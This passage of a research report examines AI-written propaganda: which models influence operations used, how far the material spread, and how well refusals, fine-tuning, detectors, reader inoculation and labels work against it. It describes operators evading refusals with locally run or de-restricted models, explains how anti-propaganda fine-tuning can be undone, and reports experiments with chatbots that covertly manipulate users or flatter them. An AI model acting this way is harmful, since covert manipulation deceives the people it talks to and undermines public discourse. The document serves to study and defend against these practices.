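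### Which model wrote them

Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, concluded that the operators ran versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own machines. It considered three versions most likely, and two of those no longer refuse requests.

Icard and colleagues tested this by having seven models rewrite articles from both collections. The test assumes that a model changes machine-written text less than human text, because machine-written text already resembles what the model would produce. They measured how little each rewrite changed with

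similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits / length of the longer text).

If turning one 1,000-character text into another of the same length takes 200 edits, the similarity is 0.8. All three suspected models changed the propaganda less than the press articles. Two Mistral models that Insikt Group had not suspected also did, and one of them showed the largest difference. Of the remaining two models, one showed no clear difference and the other changed the propaganda more. The results are therefore consistent with Insikt Group's conclusion but can't single out Llama. The leaked remarks are much stronger evidence that a model wrote at least some of the articles.

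### DC Weekly before and after it adopted a model

The French collection does not cover any period before a model was in use. Wack and colleagues had data from such a period for DC Weekly, a fake American news site that began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch. The increase would have been larger if measured against the two slow months just before the switch.

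DC Weekly had previously copied mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It now took much of its material from Fox News and a range of Russian state media. A model can translate a Russian report or give a mainstream one a new slant, so the operators no longer needed sources that already shared their views. Leaked remarks refer to instructions to be cynical about NATO and the American government, and to favour Republicans over Democrats. Other leaked remarks show that a model scored possible source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose among them.

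Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a more diverse range of topics. They had a program estimate what share *p* of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*₂₈ ln *p*₂₈)

An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of about 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures only the mix of topics within each article, so a site with one article entirely about guns and another entirely about trade would score 0, the same as a site that wrote only about guns. The change in sources and a separate analysis are better evidence that the site's coverage broadened. That analysis found much more attention to guns and crime, even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

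The researchers can't rule out that the operators also hired staff or changed their plans that September. Still, output rose, and the survey of 880 Americans showed no clear loss of persuasiveness.

It may not have mattered much whether DC Weekly's ordinary articles were persuasive. Wack and colleagues think the routine news mainly made the site look real, so that it could pass off more than a dozen carefully invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. If they are right about the routine news, the model mainly helped the site appear authoritative.

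### What operators used ChatGPT for

OpenAI publishes regular reports on the accounts it bans, and several describe attempts to fake public agreement. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) recounts a case in which Chinese operatives had ChatGPT write comments attacking a Taiwanese game whose players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then had it write an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. Propagandists who use the bandwagon device normally exaggerate how many people share a view, but these operators also faked the comments expressing it.

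Another operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its members used ChatGPT to write articles about him and then approving comments beneath them. They also attacked *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition for its coverage. Some of these comments cited a supposed refutation that one of the operation's users had edited with ChatGPT the day before it was published.

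Operators also fake evidence. An index, for example, looks like measurement even if nobody measured anything. According to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, accounts that OpenAI banned in August 2026 had promoted pro-Russian views with a bogus index of national "sovereignty".

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the most elaborate case. Russian operators controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the centre's local staff produced much of its research themselves and apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for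 fake audio recordings. But they mostly used it to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The same OpenAI report describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier.

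### How far the material spread

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In Category 1, material stayed on one platform. In Category 3, it reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4, it reached the mainstream media. Anvilogic's *OpenAI Tracks AI Abuse 2025* (2025) notes that both influence operations in OpenAI's October 2025 report were in Category 2. The table shows OpenAI's later ratings.

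| Operation | Reach that OpenAI observed | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Rudnev's defenders, February 2026 | Typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions; some articles appeared on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "Dr Godsin", February 2026 | One Facebook page had about 3,000 followers; articles appeared on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian "Rybar" network, February 2026 | Some posts had tens of thousands of views or more; no mainstream coverage | High 3 |
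| Chinese campaigns on US data centres and tariffs, June 2026 | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Iranian journalists, October 2026 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little response to comments | 4 |
| Russian research centre, October 2026 | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The scale rates material by where it appeared, not by how many people saw it or changed their minds. An article on a small regional site can therefore get a higher rating than a post with 150,000 views.

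The Rybar case comes closest to an experiment. An operator had ChatGPT write seven posts in a single batch, and six accounts on X each published one. Views ranged from 57, for a post from an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, for a post from an account with over 600,000. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the text's origin. That is very likely, although views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by only about 730. The posts were also worded differently, and some may have gained views because other accounts shared them.

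The Russian operators in Latin America found an audience by other means. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a fake recording they released during anti-government protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. People need little argument to fear losing their water at such a moment, and a claim seems more authoritative when an insider appears to have leaked it.

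A denial shows that officials had heard a rumour and thought it worth answering, but not how many people believed it or whether anyone acted on it.

### What a developer cannot see

A developer can read what users type into its own service, but it often cannot track the text afterwards. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russian operators in Latin America use its models to create campaign material. Whoever wrote as the supposed Dr Godsin also appears to have used Google's Gemini for images. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), describes operators who also used or tried to use another American company's model.

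Operators who run a model on their own computers, as CopyCop apparently did, leave no records with a developer. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described an effort that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and relied partly on locally run Chinese models. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

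OpenAI found what seemed to be traces of that campaign online, and hardly anyone had looked at them. On one YouTube channel, no video had more than four views. But according to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so some of the evidence was gone.

The operators' own reports are hard to trust, because people who write to a superior have reason to exaggerate their success. OpenAI has an interest too, because it benefits if the public associates criticism of data centres or of the company with foreign propaganda. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns Chinese accounts that criticised data centres and, in one case, appeared to be linked to accounts that attacked OpenAI. However, OpenAI also reported that the campaigns had found almost no audience and had exploited concerns about electricity prices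 that Americans already had.

### The dispute over real-world effect

In experiments, models can change opinions by several points, yet most of the operations OpenAI exposed reached few people. Simon argues that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. The posts with 57 and 150,000 views support his point about attention, as does the history of DC Weekly. Using a model more than doubled the site's output, but an invented story about yachts attracted the large audience.

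Simon's argument covers only part of what these operations do, because he does not count manipulation as persuasion. A false front also lets an operation reach an audience that someone else has built, without having to attract attention itself. One outlet that published the Iranian operation's articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

Tadepalli goes further and takes the lack of visible effects as evidence against superhuman persuasion. The obvious reply is that covert effects are hard to detect. Suppose an operation reaches 5% of a country's people and moves each of them by 4 points on a 0–100 scale. The national average then moves by

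0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points.

Two surveys of 1,000 people each, one before the campaign and one after, would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Reducing it to 0.2 points would require about 100,000 people in each survey.

During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week, and they reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. Yet researchers still debate what effect the operation had, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. If researchers can't settle the effect of an operation as large and well documented as this one, a lack of visible effects from smaller operations is weak evidence that they had none.

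People can also see an effect without knowing its cause. In March 2026, the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a false claim that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. OpenAI did not link the claim to Russian operators until October. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that nobody had previously attributed these campaigns to Russia. Until then, anyone looking for the effects of AI propaganda would have had no reason to count this claim.

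The reply does not support the idea of superhuman persuasion in the field, however. Effects too small for surveys to detect could decide a close election, but Tadepalli was not arguing against those. If models regularly moved whole populations by 10 points, ordinary polls would detect the shift. The evidence fits small or local effects much better than large ones, and it can't show how often even small ones occur.

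An operation's success doesn't prove that its language model helped. Forgers could write a script about La Paz's water supply long before ChatGPT. Josh Goldstein, who led the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, warned in an article by Hanks for the news site The Debrief that nobody should assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI. To estimate the model's contribution, an investigator would need to know what the same operators would have achieved without it. DC Weekly's output before it started using a language model comes closest to this comparison, but Wack and colleagues' study reports how much the site published and not its monthly readership.

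Some operations barely try to change opinions. The Chinese user's reports described over 100 tactics for pressuring and silencing critics, such as filing false complaints against their accounts. According to one report, operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America reported in 2023 that false news of his death was circulating. A public opinion survey would not detect the effect of a campaign that made one critic stop posting.

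## Tests of countermeasures

ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign seems to have gone ahead anyway. Propagandists can switch to another model or write the material themselves, so refusals alone can't stop them. Researchers have therefore also tried to detect propaganda in finished texts and to prepare readers for it.

### Refusals and fine-tuning

Jose and colleagues gave the same request for propaganda to seven models. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 complied. A user refused by GPT-4 could have switched to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model.

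The simplest remedy, a standing instruction against propaganda, made no real difference to GPT-4o, and the detector still classed 99% of its articles as propaganda. Jose and colleagues then tried training Llama 3.1 on 1,000 pairs of plain and propagandistic articles.

They compared three ways of training on these articles. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the plain articles and makes text like them more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both articles in each pair and makes the plain one more probable relative to the other, with a copy of the original model as the baseline. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two aims and needs no copy. If *P* is the average probability that the model gives to each token of an article, the article's odds are

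odds = *P* / (1 − *P*),

and ORPO increases the plain article's odds divided by the propaganda article's odds. Suppose *P* is 0.2 for the plain article and 0.5 for the propaganda. The odds are 0.25 and 1, so the ratio is 0.25. If training reverses the two probabilities, the ratio rises to 4.

The researchers then asked each version for propaganda about 250 new claims.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
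|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The same detector had helped to sort the training articles, so the models may partly have learned to pass its check. But two people also checked 50 of the ORPO version's articles, and one found a single piece of propaganda while the other found none. The experiment leaves open whether the model could still write a moving charity appeal, which many honest users would want. A plain style also doesn't make an article true or fair, as the tobacco industry's pamphlet showed.

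Someone who controls the model can undo this kind of training. Jose and colleagues left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, which anyone with the files could delete to restore the original model. A developer could merge the extra weights into the original ones before release, but a propagandist could then retrain the model with the preferences reversed. The original training needed only 1,000 pairs of articles and one data-centre processor, and undoing it would probably take no more. CopyCop's operators may already have used a version of Llama 3 that no longer refuses requests. The defence is much stronger when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users can't change the weights.

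### Detecting propaganda in a text

A detector can check any text, whoever or whatever wrote it. Researchers usually score detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of the detector's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of real instances that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) asked models which of 14 propaganda techniques appeared anywhere in a news article. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.78 (F1 0.64). It found most of the techniques that human annotators had marked, but nearly half of the techniques it reported were ones the annotators had not marked.

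A detector's results depend heavily on how much it has to specify. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested several tasks on English sentences, using a list of 23 techniques.

| Task | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a sentence contains propaganda | Coin toss | 0.47 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.66 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 |
| | Small model fine-tuned on several tasks | 0.74 |
| Find each passage and name its technique | Small model fine-tuned for this task | 0.26 |

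GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the leading models, and their successors may do better. But the labels are part of the difficulty, since human annotators often disagree about where a technique begins or whether it is there.

The difference between naming a technique and finding it also helps explain an earlier result. In 2024 Jose and Greenstadt found that GPT-4 scored at most 0.16 on six techniques, compared with 0.67 for a smaller model, trained on labelled articles, that won a 2020 competition called SemEval. But the 0.67 seems to come from a part of the competition in which the organisers supplied the passages and entrants only had to name the techniques. GPT-4 apparently had to find the passages too. On the same articles, *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* reports a score of only about 0.24 for a model fine-tuned to do both.

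Detectors are also much better at some techniques than others. In Creanga and colleagues' test, the best score by any model was 0.95 for loaded language and 0.64 for appeals to fear, but only 0.43 for appeals to authority and 0.21 for bandwagon appeals. A high score for loaded language is easier to get because it is so common in these articles. If nine articles in ten contained it, a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, and would also score 0.95.

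People have trouble with some of the same techniques. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators had the most difficulty with techniques such as straw men, red herrings and oversimplified causes. To recognise a straw man, a reader has to remember what the opponent actually said. A propagandist who wanted to avoid detection could therefore use fewer charged words and more bad arguments.

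A detector's flags are also less reliable when propaganda is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of propaganda sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 28 sentences in 100 are propaganda, as in Kmainasi and colleagues' English collection, it flags about 22 correctly and 7 wrongly. If only 2 in 100 are propaganda, it flags fewer than 2 correctly and about 10 wrongly. Someone who used it on ordinary news would soon learn to ignore it. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a real tool that highlights 23 techniques in nine languages, with an average F1 of 0.24 per technique.

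Language models can also supply training material for detectors. *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang and McKeown, 2022) describes a training set built from genuine news articles. An early language model replaced an important sentence in each article with a false one, then added either loaded language or an invented statement by an authority. The set contained 2,256 articles after workers had checked that the new claims were false. Detectors trained on it scored 3.6 to 7.7 points out of 100 higher on false news written by people than detectors trained on other machine-made articles. The result dates from before ChatGPT, and today's propaganda may look different. A detector that learns what false quotations tend to look like also still can't tell whether the person quoted exists.

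### Inoculating readers

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that weak objections, together with replies to them, could prepare people for stronger attacks on their beliefs, much as the weakened germ in a vaccine prepares the body for the real one. He tested this with beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who had read objections and replies held on to these beliefs better than people who had read only supporting arguments. They were also better protected against objections they had not seen before.

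That last result matters for propaganda, because nobody can rebut every false claim in advance. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and their colleagues therefore teach people to recognise techniques. In their game *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which tweets that used common misinformation techniques seemed less reliable to players after the game.

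If people rate the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7, lower ratings for misleading headlines are not enough to show that the training works, because people may have become suspicious of everything.

| | Honest headlines | Manipulative headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Afterwards, if people are more discerning | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Afterwards, if people are only more suspicious | 4 | 3 | 1 |

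A test with only manipulative headlines could not distinguish the last two rows. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. But it also cites five studies, with 7,286 people, in which training against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the manipulation, but helped them judge what was true only if the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Recognising manipulation doesn't reliably show whether a story is true, because true stories can be manipulative and false ones calm.

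Inoculation and advance warnings moderately increase resistance to persuasion, on average. A meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), found effects with a *d* of about 0.35 to 0.43. If answers have a standard deviation of 25, that is about 9 to 11 points on a 0–100 scale. Effects outside the laboratory may be smaller. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a campaign by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues that showed 90-second video advertisements about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Viewers who answered a test question within about a day were only around 5% better at recognising the techniques than people who had not seen the videos.

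The protection can also fade. In 2021 the psychologist Rakoen Maertens and his colleagues reported that the effect of *Bad News* lasted at least three months among players they tested repeatedly. In a second experiment without the repeated tests, the effect was no longer detectable after two months. The tests may have worked as reminders.

Most of this research used headlines, posts and short videos. It is uncertain whether the findings apply to conversations with a model, because the most persuasive models used many factual claims, and people hardly noticed when those claims were wrong. Training people to spot scapegoating, for example, does not help them check a statistic about mortgage rates.

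### Labels and warnings

Many proposed laws would require labels on machine-written text. Gallegos and colleagues tested such labels in 2024 by giving 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Almost everyone in the first group believed the label, yet the message changed their views about as much as it did for people who saw no label. The difference was 0.1 points out of 100, with a margin of error of about 1.8.

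The exception was older people, for whom the AI label made the message about 3 points less persuasive than the human label did. The researchers had also chosen subjects on which few people have strong views and had corrected factual errors in the messages, so labels might matter more for other texts. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI, though people may still be swayed by an argument they judge unpersuasive.

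Telling people what a model is trying to do works better than only labeling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and evidence. Its arguments moved people by 12.6 points when they were told nothing about it and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as AI. When people also saw its instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it would hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

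The disclosure revealed the chatbot's purpose, method and concealment at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The disclosure also relied on honest information from whoever ran the chatbot, which a covert operation would not provide.

A platform or a school can give a general warning without knowing anything about a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people before a political conversation that users can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48%. Telling people which side the model would take made no clear difference.

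The 48% depends partly on how the researchers averaged their results. In points, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06, about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 without a warning. The warnings were easy to add and did not clearly lower people's trust in AI in general. But people read them just before talking to the model, and the effect might fade if they saw them every day.

Smith and colleagues marked manipulation during the conversation. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a model for advice while it secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After the third reply, some participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by tags showing which replies used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on a reply to see the exact words and an explanation. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the model's goal in this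 group, compared with 15.3 points among those who saw neither the notice nor the tags.

No real interface could yet work this way, because the tags came from the manipulating model's own plan, which stated the technique it was about to use. When the researchers had another model identify the techniques from the text alone, its agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance. The initial notice was also a warning, so it may account for some of the 12-point difference.

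Warnings don't always reduce a model's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested, with 2,610 participants, warnings about a chatbot that tended to flatter people and agree with them. The more explicit warnings made participants see the chatbot as less objective but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. Perhaps people have less reason to resist a chatbot that tells them they are right.

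None of these experiments compared a misleading chatbot with an honest one whose advice people should have accepted, so they can't show whether the warnings made people more discerning or led them to discount whatever a chatbot said. Orchinik and Rand's result on general trust is reassuring, but someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument after reading a warning. To find out, researchers would need to show the same warning before accurate and inaccurate conversations and compare how much each kind persuaded people.

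### Current rules

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models for covert influence operations, but they can enforce this only on their own services. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An article that shifts opinions by a few points would rarely meet that test. Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but it does not govern chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending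 its approach to chatbots, with disclosures of purpose that authorities can audit. Enforcing any of these rules requires identifying who is responsible, and this took about seven months in the case of the false claim about Ecuador.
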